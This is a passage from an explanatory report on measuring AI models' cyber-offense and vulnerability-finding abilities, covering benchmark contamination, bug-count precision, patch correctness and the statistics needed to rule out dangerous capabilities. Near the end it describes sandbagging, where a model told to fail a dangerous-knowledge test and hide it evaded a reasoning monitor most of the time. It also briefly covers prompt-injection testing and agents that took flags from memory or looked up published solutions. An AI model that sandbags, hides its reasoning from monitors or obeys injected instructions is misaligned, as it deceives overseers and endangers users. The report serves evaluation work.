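This prevents word-for-word copying, but a model that has memorized how an attack works can rewrite it for new addresses. Lee and Brumley acknowledge that they have not ruled out memorization. They saw agents recall general techniques, as a human expert would, rather than complete attacks.

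OpenAI found a more troubling case. In one task, Astra received the description and fix for CVE-2023-6702 but failed to exploit the flaw. It then recalled a different flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and achieved code execution through that one instead. The task used an old version of V8 that predated the fix for the second flaw.

Besides memorization, ExploitBench has another problem. Its test for code execution confirms that the attacker's instructions ran, but not which flaw allowed them to run. A similar benchmark, ExploitGym, has an AI agent check that each successful attack used the intended flaw. Lee and Brumley prefer fixed rules because an AI judge may give different verdicts on the same attack. Consistency is an advantage, but a consistent rule can still give credit for an attack that used an unintended flaw.

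OpenAI describes only this case and does not say how many of the 41 tasks had the same problem. Astra may also have solved this task properly in another attempt, because a flaw counts as fully solved if any of five attempts achieves code execution.

### From 100% to 39%

OpenAI said that contamination may have inflated Astra's score, so it built a second version of the benchmark from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after the end of Astra's training data. The system card says only that Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's release announcement gives the scores.

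| | Original ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 41 | 20 |
| What earns credit | Any of 16 capabilities, with full credit for code execution | Apparently only code execution |
| How attempts count | Best of five | Apparently an average |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits |

OpenAI explains in a footnote that Sol's 5.5% resulted from the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings with fewer limits. It gives no second score for Astra, so Astra's 39.0% and Sol's 11.5% may not have been measured under equal conditions.

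With 20 vulnerabilities, the 95% Wilson interval around 39% runs from 21% to 60%. This interval is the widest because it assumes Astra either always or never succeeds on a given vulnerability. All three scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit ten attempts at each vulnerability. If all 20 were equally difficult, those 200 attempts would give an interval of 32% to 46%. The right interval is probably closer to the wide one, because some vulnerabilities are much easier to exploit than others.

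Astra's lead over Sol is probably real. Rounded to whole vulnerabilities, the scores are about 8 of 20 and 2 of 20, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.06. A paired test that used every attempt might well find a significant difference, but it would require the results for each vulnerability.

### Was it memory or difficulty?

Even the wide interval ends far below 100%, so luck in the choice of vulnerabilities does not explain Astra's 61-point drop. But memorization is only one possible cause.

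The change in scoring could account for much of the difference. If Astra had a 39% chance of success on every vulnerability, it would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92% of them (1 − 0.61⁵). If it always succeeded on 39% of them and never on the rest, its best-of-five score would stay at 39%. Astra's best-of-five score on the newer set could therefore be anywhere from 39% to 92%, and partial credit would raise it further.

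The newer set may also be harder. It requires attacks on official releases of Chrome as well as on V8 itself, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 vulnerabilities may not allow code execution. If only 12 did, an average of 39% would mean that Astra succeeded in 65% of its attempts on those 12.

Sol's score fell by 67 points, slightly more than Astra's. The newer set being harder could explain this, but Sol may have seen the older flaws in training too, so its fall does not show whether difficulty or prior exposure was the cause.

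A better comparison would add a model that had seen neither set, and score every model the same way on both. Suppose such a model scored 50% on the old set and 30% on the new one. The newer set would then appear 20 points harder, and the remaining 41 points of Astra's fall would be the estimated effect of prior exposure. But if the results were unrelated, this estimate would have a margin of error of about 33 points, mainly because the newer set is so small.

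The comparison also needs a suitable model. A model old enough to have seen neither set may be too weak to succeed on either, and evaluators would learn nothing from comparing two scores of zero. They could avoid this problem by counting intermediate capabilities, which even weak models sometimes achieve. Astra's 100% is also the highest possible score, so it may hide how easy the old set was for Astra.

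Evaluators could also sort the vulnerabilities by disclosure date and test several models with different knowledge cutoffs. If memory is the main cause, each model's success rate should drop at its own cutoff. If newer vulnerabilities are harder, all the models should do worse from the same date. This would take far more than 20 vulnerabilities. They should also be of similar types, since Lee and Brumley found that most models did much better on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact format for web programs, than on flaws in its just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript while it runs.

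Other results show that Astra does not depend on memory alone. OpenAI reports that it found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the newer test. On SRE-Bench, which uses privately developed programs, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol. These results support the conclusion that Astra is the stronger model, but they don't show how much contamination added to its 100% score.

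Memorized attacks can also be dangerous, because many computers run outdated software, and an attack reconstructed from an old article works on them as well as an original one. A high score on old flaws is relevant to the threat to those computers, but it is weak evidence that a model can exploit flaws nobody has described yet.

### Where 1,056 flags came from

The same uncertainty affects capture-the-flag tasks. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) cite the CTFusion experiment, in which agents solved 14.4% of tasks from a reused public collection but only 6.3% of tasks from live competitions. The newer tasks may simply have been harder. Giving one agent web search raised its score from 12.6% to 24.1%, and several of its flags came from published solutions.

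Milner and colleagues took a more direct approach by examining the traces, the records of what agents did in each run. Six models attempted 240 tasks from four public benchmarks, including Cybench and InterCode-CTF, for 1,435 attempts in all. Each attempt could cost up to $3. The team excluded 47 attempts that it could not evaluate. In the rest, the agents recovered 1,056 flags.

The team's software found where each flag first appeared in the trace. A language model then judged whether the agent had carried out a real attack on the target before that point. When a flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning, a person decided how the agent had obtained it.

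| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the target successfully | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out the answer by reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Found the flag without a demonstrated attack | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled it from training or looked it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

About 27% of the flags did not come from an attack the agent carried out. But an agent can legitimately solve some tasks by reasoning alone, such as decoding a message without running code. Excluding flags obtained legitimately in this way, 16.2% of the successes had no good evidence behind them. The share ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny, one of the four benchmarks, to 31.0% on Cybench.

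Most of these successes were due to weaknesses in the tasks rather than contamination. For instance, a flag might be readable in a program file, so an agent could find it without exploiting anything. But only five tasks exposed the flag to all six models. On many others, some models attacked the target while others found a shortcut, so removing a few bad tasks would not solve the problem.

In two of the cases Milner and colleagues describe, the test environment was at fault. DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it needed, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from memory. Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach its target and found the organizers' solution on GitHub. Blocked connections led to successes on broken tests in these cases, but the joint government exercise showed that they can also make a model fail a task it might have solved.

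The 17 flags that models recalled or looked up are a lower bound on contamination. A model that remembers the method from a published solution and carries it out on the target is counted as having attacked successfully, so the study would not detect the kind of memory that lets a model reconstruct an old V8 attack.

The verdicts are also imperfect. Security researchers rechecked a sample of 92 cases without seeing the original verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was real and 86.7% of the verdicts that no attack had been demonstrated. If the researchers were right, and those error rates held for all the flags, about 50 of the supposed attacks were not real and about 20 of the supposed shortcuts were real attacks. The share of flags without good evidence of an attack would then rise from 16% to about 19%. On very easy tasks, even a person may be unable to tell an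 attack from a shortcut.

Counting only demonstrated attacks reduces the overall success rate from 76% to 55%. Each model's score falls by a similar amount, between 17 and 23 percentage points, but the ranking changes noticeably. The six models' scores were so close that small changes could reorder them, as with the nearly equal fuzzers in the FuzzBench archive. The correction therefore matters more for how capable the agents seem than for which one is best.

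There is no obvious low-effort substitute for reading the traces. Milner and colleagues tried a keyword search on the command that first revealed each flag. It marked 28% of the real attacks as suspicious and 29% of the unsupported successes, so it was almost useless for telling them apart. The same command can come from careful analysis in one run and a lucky shortcut in another, depending on what came before it.

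### Private, fresh and randomized tasks

Evaluators can make tasks harder to learn in advance by keeping them private, replacing them regularly or changing their details in every run. Each of these methods makes the results harder to check or compare.

Private tasks such as those in SRE-Bench keep solutions out of training data, unless someone leaks them. But outsiders cannot rerun the test, look for broken tasks or check whether the grader accepts the wrong vulnerability. OpenAI found the problem with CVE-2024-0517 on a public benchmark, where anyone can inspect the tasks and the grader. Giving an independent tester access to a private set would restore some of this scrutiny.

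Fresh tasks protect against memorization only until the next model's training data includes them. The June–August vulnerabilities will probably be useless for this purpose within about a year. New sets also differ in difficulty, which makes progress hard to measure. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running at least one older model on every new set and publishing each set once they have replaced it. The older model must be the same version each time and must not be able to look up solutions online.

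Randomized tasks are the easiest to reproduce. If evaluators publish the program that generates the tasks and the random seeds they used, anyone can recreate the test or use new seeds to make new versions of it. ExploitBench also fixes the date of every piece of software it depends on, so anyone who rebuilds a task later gets the same environment.

However, randomization only stops tools from reusing the details that change. Changing the memory addresses breaks a copied attack, but a memorized method can still work. New four-byte values would not have fixed LAVA-M either, because fuzzers could by then pass that kind of check whatever the value. To test whether a tool can handle unfamiliar bugs, evaluators also have to vary the kind of bug, and doing that realistically still takes expert work.

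Evaluators can use a public set to check the method and a private or recent set for the main score. If the two sets are similar in difficulty and scored the same way, a large gap between their scores suggests contamination. OpenAI's two versions of ExploitBench come close to this design, but the second set is small, unpublished and apparently scored differently, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the gap is due to memorization.

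## Counting the vulnerabilities that AI finds and fixes

A search for unknown vulnerabilities in current software avoids contamination, because no model can have memorized a flaw that nobody has found yet. But there is no complete list of the software's vulnerabilities to compare the results against, so nobody knows how many the search missed.

Precision is the share of reports that are real, and recall is the share of existing bugs that the search found. A raw count hides both. Suppose two tools search a program that has 40 bugs:

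| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 20 |
| Reports of a real bug | 30 | 18 |
| Different bugs found | 10 | 18 |
| Precision | 30% | 90% |
| Recall | 25% | 45% |

Tool A has five times as many reports as tool B, and it still leads by 30 to 18 without the false ones. But A reported each of its bugs three times on average, so those 30 reports cover only 10 bugs, and B found almost twice as many. B's reports also waste less of the developers' time, since they would have to read ten of A's reports for every bug they learned about, and only about one of B's.

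### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and these partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic gives examples from a few partners but does not say how many of the ten thousand had been checked or how many were duplicates.

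Anthropic publishes much more about its own search of open-source software. Its public dashboard tracks findings from discovery to repair (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares the dashboard's November figures, which cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models, with the May figures. Most of the May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026).

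| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that reviewers checked | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Candidates that reviewers judged real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Vulnerabilities patched | 97 | 629 |

The candidates are the closest equivalent of a fuzzer's "unique" crashes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any "distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. Quoting the 37,966 candidates as a number of vulnerabilities is the same mistake as counting 57,142 crashes as 57,142 bugs.

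Outside security firms reproduce the candidates they receive and judge whether each is a real bug. They confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 they checked. This sample was not random, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look severe, so the share of real bugs among the other 31,590 candidates could differ from 94.2% by far more than the random error of about 0.6 percentage points. Before removing duplicates, the number of real findings could be anywhere from 6,009, if none of the unchecked candidates are real, to 37,599, if all of them are.

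The 94.2% precision is also generous because it counts bugs that someone had already reported, as well as real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix because, for example, an attacker could not normally reach them. Anthropic explains that the firms can't know how maintainers will judge a bug, and suggests patches as a more reliable measure of impact.

In the November update, the total number of reports fell from the previous month because Anthropic discovered that many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings. It stopped counting these, along with some findings it had withdrawn. The dashboard does not say how many duplicates Anthropic removed, so readers can't calculate how much duplicates inflated the earlier figures.

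### How severe the findings were

By May, Claude had rated 6,202 of its candidates as high or critical. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and agreed with that rating for 1,094, or 62.4%. Anthropic applied this percentage to all 6,202 and estimated that nearly 3,900 would prove to be high or critical. This estimate is reasonable if the unchecked candidates resemble the checked ones.

Maintainers' ratings also suggest that Claude overstates severity. Garrity (2026), writing for the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public record in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of the findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If Claude gave a high or critical rating to nearly everything that maintainers did, then maintainers agreed with about 56% of its high or critical ratings, close to the reviewers'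 62%. These findings may not be typical, because maintainers' ratings usually come from published advisories.

Garrity also quotes Anthropic's original April claim of "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities." By late May, outside reviewers had confirmed about a thousand in open-source software. The claim may well have been true, but much of the evidence for it was Claude's own judgment of severity.

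### Confirmations and fixes

The published figures do not include how many reports maintainers accepted. The dashboard counts a report as "acknowledged" if the maintainer responded, and that response could be a rejection. Garrity's analysis, from around September, found 202 fixed findings in the public record and 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn. A withdrawn finding may still be real, because Anthropic also withdraws duplicates of known issues. In 18 cases, the maintainers had patched the bug before Anthropic reported it.

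The bug may be real in such a case, but reporting it did not make the software safer.

The number of patches is the hardest figure to inflate, but it is a poor measure of what the model can find. By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported findings. The 629 patches were 1.7% of the 37,966 candidates, mostly because Anthropic had reported so few of them. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic withholds them on the grounds that publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers.

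As a partial solution, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, which is a code computed from the finding's full description. When the company later releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. A matching hash doesn't show that the claim was right.

### Good reports and worthless ones

Some developers benefited a great deal. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'.

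By contrast, the maintainers of curl received five findings from Mythos Preview, of which one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms, according to Garrity. Precision for vulnerabilities was therefore 20%, with a 95% interval of 4% to 62%. Developers had already searched curl heavily, including with AI tools, so it probably had few vulnerabilities left to find. Precision depends on the target as well as the tool, because a tool that raises the same number of false alarms everywhere will have lower precision where real bugs are scarce.

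Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and even good reports take up their time. High- and critical-severity bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says that maintainers also face a "deluge" of low-quality AI-generated reports from others, but doesn't say how many. Published counts probably make AI bug-finding look more precise than it is in general, because successful projects publish the bugs they found and worthless reports usually leave no public record.

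### Why discovery is harder to measure than exploitation

ExploitBench and similar tests measure how well models exploit known flaws. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, mostly of this kind, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a major advance in developing exploits.

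Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it looked at CVEs from 21 notable organizations instead. The number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, just as companies began using Mythos Preview.

However, the companies were also searching much harder. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for the model's use, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same bugs. The increase in CVEs is good evidence that the whole effort worked, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the better model and how much from the bigger budget. CVE totals also depend on who requests the identifiers, as with the fuzzing papers that claimed hundreds of CVEs.

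The Firefox comparison has a similar problem. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. The earlier search may have removed some of the easier bugs, which would make the later result more impressive, but Anthropic does not say how much effort went into either search.

Epoch AI also points to evidence that earlier AI tools were already good at finding vulnerabilities. The security startup AISLE says that even small open models can recognize several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased, although recognizing a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. The lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding issues than earlier tools.

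Epoch AI therefore thinks the model's main advantage in discovery may be that it reports fewer false positives and judges severity better. Garrity's figures are consistent with this, because Claude could judge severity better than earlier models and still overstate it. To measure the improvement in discovery itself, evaluators would need to give an old and a new model the same budget on the same unpatched code, then compare the distinct bugs that reviewers confirm.

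Such a test would show which model found more bugs, but not what share of the bugs either had found. Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of that share, called recall. Suppose one finds 60 real bugs, another finds 50, and 30 are the same. The second search found half of the first one's bugs, so its recall is about 50%, and the 50 bugs it found are about half of a total of 100. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. Bugs that are easy for one tool to find are usually easy for others too, so the searches overlap more than independent ones would, and the method tends to overestimate recall.

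### DARPA's contest with 63 planted bugs

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to build systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours. The organizers had planted the vulnerabilities, so they knew how many there were.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, describe the competition's design using the organizers' data. The scored challenges used 24 open-source projects written in C or Java. The organizers added 63 vulnerabilities, mostly written by hand and inspired by old real ones, so that models could not simply recall the answers. In some challenges, a system had to search the whole project, and in others it had to decide whether a recent code change had introduced a flaw.

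To earn points for discovery, a system had to submit an input that triggered the vulnerability, not just a report. Each team got credit for only one such input per vulnerability. Further inputs did not lower the team's accuracy, but they could lower its score, because the organizers scored only the last one and gave less credit for later submissions. One team's system, Lacrosse, generated more than 1,200 inputs for a single vulnerability before it ran out of resources and crashed. It finished last with 9.6 points, while the winner, Team Atlanta, had 392.8.

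The organizers penalized wrong submissions by multiplying a team's score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r was the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, and one with 50% accuracy lost only about 6%. The penalty still decided second place, because Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before it lost 16.3 of them for inaccuracy.

According to the final results in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, a recall of 86%, and patched 43, or 68%. (DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified, but 43 of 54 would be 80%.) DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* had put the total at 70, for a recall of 77%. The organizers, who had planted the vulnerabilities themselves, later corrected the total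 to 63.

The 86% also combines the results of seven systems, so it resembles a best-of-seven score. Treating the 63 vulnerabilities as a random sample of similar ones gives a 95% interval of 75% to 92%.

### What planted bugs make measurable

Because Zhang, Park and colleagues already knew the vulnerabilities, they could test how hard the contest was. They ran an ordinary fuzzer on each vulnerable target three times, for up to six hours per run. It found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities in at least one run, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The contest systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed. The researchers credit this mainly to language models, which can work out a complicated file format from the code that reads it.

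Ground truth also exposes errors in de-duplication. One project had five very similar vulnerabilities on different lines of the same function. Some systems grouped crashes by function, so they treated the five as one and discarded valid findings. Nobody would have noticed this without the organizers' list of known vulnerabilities. However, a developer might reasonably call all five a single mistake, since some systems recognized the pattern and fixed every instance with one patch.

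Repeated trials also mattered because one vulnerability crashed its program only on the second execution. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that checked an input only once discarded working inputs.

Planted bugs may not resemble natural ones. Some were obvious backdoors marked with the word "flag", and a system could repair them by deleting the code. The code changes that contained a planted bug were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while those without one ran from 3,200 lines to over a million. In ordinary development, the size of a change is a less reliable clue to whether it contains a bug. The organizers also supplied the small programs that feed inputs into the software, which a team starting from scratch would have to write. The 86% is therefore a precise measure of recall on these planted bugs, but recall on natural bugs could be much lower.

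The systems also found some natural bugs, but counts differ. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang, Park and colleagues count 25. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers later reproduced 27. Some of these bugs did not matter for security. The developers of Apache POI, for instance, warn users to expect any kind of exception when the software processes documents, so they don't consider an input that causes one a vulnerability. Developers had already fixed some of the other bugs. Nobody can calculate recall for natural bugs, and precision depends on whose definition of a vulnerability applies.

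One of the finalists, FuzzingBrain, has since searched other open-source software. Woeste reports that it found 62 vulnerabilities, of which maintainers confirmed 43 and patched 36. Its precision is therefore at least 69%, and could rise if maintainers confirm more. These totals are far smaller than Anthropic's, but they include the number of confirmed vulnerabilities, which Anthropic's dashboard doesn't show.

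### Patches that stop only one attack

Testers usually check a patch by rerunning the input that used to crash the program. If the program no longer crashes and its other tests still pass, they count the bug as fixed. But the patch may have blocked only one way of triggering the flaw.

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) describes an incomplete fix in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. If an archive contained a file named "../escape.txt", where the two dots mean the parent folder, the library would write that file outside the destination folder. In 2016, the developers made it reject any file whose full path did not begin with the destination's path. This stopped the reported attack, but an attacker could still write to a neighboring folder whose name began with the destination folder's name. For example, if the destination was /tmp/x/target, the path /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f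 passed the check. The developers fixed this more than nine years later by requiring a slash after the destination folder's name.

Iranmanesh and colleagues' system, P2Patch, looks for such gaps. One agent writes a patch and another attacks the patched program. If the attacking agent finds a new way to exploit the same flaw, the first agent has to block that too. In tests on 101 known vulnerabilities, the attacking agent found a different working exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had blocked the original one. The true share of incomplete patches could be higher, because the agent may have missed some exploits.

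The team then tested the final patches on separate exploits that neither agent had seen. Patches that Claude Code wrote in a single pass blocked 78.1% of the exploits that the developers' own fix blocked, and P2Patch's patches blocked 84.7%. The exploits need to be separate for the same reason that a tuned agent needs to be scored on new tasks.

A patch can also stop the crash but break something else in the program. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a bug in the programming language PHP. Its range function, which produces a list of numbers, crashed when one of its two inputs was an empty list. A patch that rejected every input of an unexpected type would stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but it would also reject range(9.9, '0'), which is supposed to work because PHP converts the text '0' into a number.

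Le and colleagues therefore also use the tests that developers wrote when they fixed each bug. They collected 112 real bugs with such tests and found that AI agents' patches often stopped the crash but failed the developers' tests. Newer models did only slightly better on those tests. This standard is stricter, but it could sometimes reject a correct patch that fixes the bug differently than the developers did.

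Human developers also write incomplete fixes. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) lists examples in the widely used Python projects PyYAML, Pillow and Django. Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 released patches, but some of them may not fully fix the flaw.

### Rechecking patches that passed

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a patch had to stop every input that any team or the organizers had produced to trigger the vulnerability. This test is much stronger than replaying one crash, because seven systems often find different ways to trigger the same bug. The organizers also tested the software's normal functions. They then credited the smallest set of patches that covered all the fixed vulnerabilities and marked the rest as inaccurate, so submitting many versions of a patch could lower a team's score.

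Zhang, Park and colleagues measured how much automated tests can miss. They gave two simpler patching agents, Claude Code and a specialized agent called MultiRetrieval, the planted vulnerabilities and inputs that triggered them. Two reviewers then independently examined the patches that passed the automated checks.

| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities with a patch that passed automated checks | 53 of 63 (84%) | 57 of 63 (90%) |
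| Rejected by reviewers | 20 | 26 |
| Correctly patched | 33 of 63 (52%) | 31 of 63 (49%) |

MultiRetrieval was slightly ahead on automated checks alone, but Claude Code was slightly ahead after manual review. Both gaps are small enough to be chance. More importantly, 38% of the apparent successes for one agent and 46% for the other were wrong. Some patches replaced an infinite loop with an arbitrary limit on repetitions. One patch stopped an image program from crashing but made it draw the wrong colors at the edges of pictures, and another stopped a crash by introducing a memory leak.

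Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so current agents may do much better. The error rates also don't apply to the contest's 43 patched vulnerabilities, because those patches had to pass tests with many more inputs. Most of the finalists' systems made fewer such mistakes than the simpler agents, but the study still found incorrect patches among the finalists' submissions. A count of patches that passed the tests is therefore an upper limit on the number of correct patches.

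Checking every patch by hand is slow. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) cites 16 minutes per patch, and proposes running automated checks first so that people only have to examine the patches that pass. When there are thousands of patches, evaluators could review a random sample and report the share that was correct, with a confidence interval.

### What the search cost

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task. The presentation defines a task as any successful submission, whether an input, a patch, an assessment of a bug report or a bundle linking several of these, so $152 is not the average cost of finding or fixing a vulnerability. The teams spent about $359,000 in all, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted vulnerabilities found. The $6,600 includes the cost of patching and of seven systems repeatedly finding the same bugs.

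If the $152 is the total cost divided by the number of successes, there were about 2,360 successes. But even if every team had scored for an input, a patch and a bundle on all 63 vulnerabilities, and had correctly assessed all 13 bug reports, there would have been only about 1,400. The teams also found real vulnerabilities, but too few to explain the difference. So DARPA's average probably includes duplicate submissions, which would make each success look cheaper.

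Accounting for cost can also change a ranking. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points and spent about $103,000, or 3.8 points per thousand dollars. Trail of Bits earned 5.5 points per thousand dollars, and Theori earned 6.6. This does not show that Theori would have won with a larger budget. The Theori and Trail of Bits systems both saved money because they stopped working partway through, and later points might have cost more to earn.

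The length of a search matters for the same reason. Tools usually find the easy bugs first, so a count after a day can't be compared fairly with one after a month, and the average cost per bug will understate the cost of finding the next one. Evaluators could plot the number of distinct, confirmed bugs against the money and time spent. Anthropic's dashboard shows how many findings reached each stage, but not how much money or time the search took.

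## Proving a danger absent is harder than comparing two tools

Fuzzing researchers usually test whether fuzzer A beats fuzzer B. A company deciding whether to release an AI model has to ask whether the model's ability to attack computers is below a dangerous level. A test designed to find differences can give the company false comfort, because a small test can easily miss a difference that exists.

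Suppose an old model succeeds in 10 of 50 attempts and its successor in 12 of 50. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.81, so the difference is far from statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 20. If a rise of 5 points would be dangerous, the experiment has not ruled it out.

Companies use non-significant results as reassurance. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says a decline in one image-safety score "is not statistically significant". Readers would need the confidence interval to know whether the test was precise enough to exclude a serious decline.

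Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend equivalence tests for such results. The evaluator first decides how large a change would be acceptable, then checks whether the data exclude anything larger. For a dangerous capability, only increases matter. Unlike a superiority test, which starts by assuming that the models are equal, a rule-out test starts by assuming an unacceptable increase, so a small experiment will usually fail to clear the model. If both models in the example really succeed 20% of the time, ruling out a 5-point rise with 80% power takes about 790 attempts with each.

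### 299 failures in a row

An evaluator can also set a limit for a single model, such as a 1% chance of success per attempt. The evaluator then needs 299 straight failures to show with 95% confidence that the model's success rate is below 1%, because a model with a true rate of 1% would fail that many times in a row just under 5% of the time.

| Limit on success per attempt | Straight failures needed | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries at that limit |
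|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 99% |
| 5% | 59 | 92% |
| 1% | 299 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5% |

If the model succeeds once, showing that its success rate is below the 1% limit takes 473 attempts instead of 299. Even an acceptable model can easily fail the test. A model with a true success rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 attempts without a success only 22% of the time.

Comparing two models does not always take fewer attempts than ruling out a danger. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 attempts with each model. A dozen attempts were enough on AISI's Zero Energy range only because one model always succeeded and the other always failed. A test to rule out a rare event cannot benefit from such a large gap.

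The last column of the table shows why rare successes matter. An attacker with a 5% chance of success per try has an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of failing all 50 independent tries, and so a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

Testers therefore need many more attempts than the attacker they are worried about. If they make 50 attempts and all fail, the true success rate per attempt could still be high enough for an attacker with 50 tries to succeed 95% of the time. To be 95% confident that this attacker has at most a 10% chance of success, the testers would need 1,422 straight failures.

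### When attempts are not independent

The 92% figure assumes that every try has the same 5% chance, whatever happened before. But an agent might average 5% because it can always break into one target in 20 and never into the others. Fifty tries at one target would then be no better than one, although an attacker who tried 50 different targets would probably get into at least one. Real attackers can also learn from their failures, and defenders can notice the attempts and block them.

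OpenAI reports that the security company Gray Swan tested models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent. With 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt on Astra had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6%, and at least one of 100 attempts would succeed in 45% of scenarios. If attacks instead always worked in the same 8.5% of scenarios and never worked in the rest, 100 attempts would still succeed in only 8.5%.

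A long series of failures is also weaker evidence that a danger is absent when the attempts are not independent. A fault in a scaffold can affect all three hundred attempts made with it, just as a blocked download made both models fail all ten attempts at one task in the joint government exercise. Kaur points out that an expert who makes a hundred probes, adapting each to the last, has carried out only one trial. An independent repetition has to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed.

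A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of Sol's. This does not show that Astra would underperform without being told to, but if a model did, all 299 failures could have the same cause, and the limit calculated from them would be meaningless.

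### The cost of a miss and of a false alarm

A 95% confidence level is only a convention. Kaur instead bases the required strength of evidence on how much harm each of the two possible errors would do. If releasing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, the company should release the model only when the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1 to 100. If the odds start out even, the tests must shift them by a factor of 100.

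The number of tests needed depends on how well each one separates dangerous models from safe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time with a dangerous model and 10% of the time with a safe one, which might succeed through a shortcut or a grading error. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with a safe model, so three independent failures multiply the odds that the model is safe by 729. If the campaign succeeded 85% of the time with a safe model, each failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5, and it would take 12 failures to multiply them by at least 100. Kaur recommends measuring the success rate for dangerous models by testing a model known to have the capability, which few laboratories report doing.

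Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power in safety studies instead of the usual 80%, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. This takes about two-thirds more runs. They also recommend reporting results both with and without corrections for multiple comparisons. A strict correction prevents false claims of superiority in a fuzzing paper with 28 comparisons, but it can hide a real risk in a safety test.

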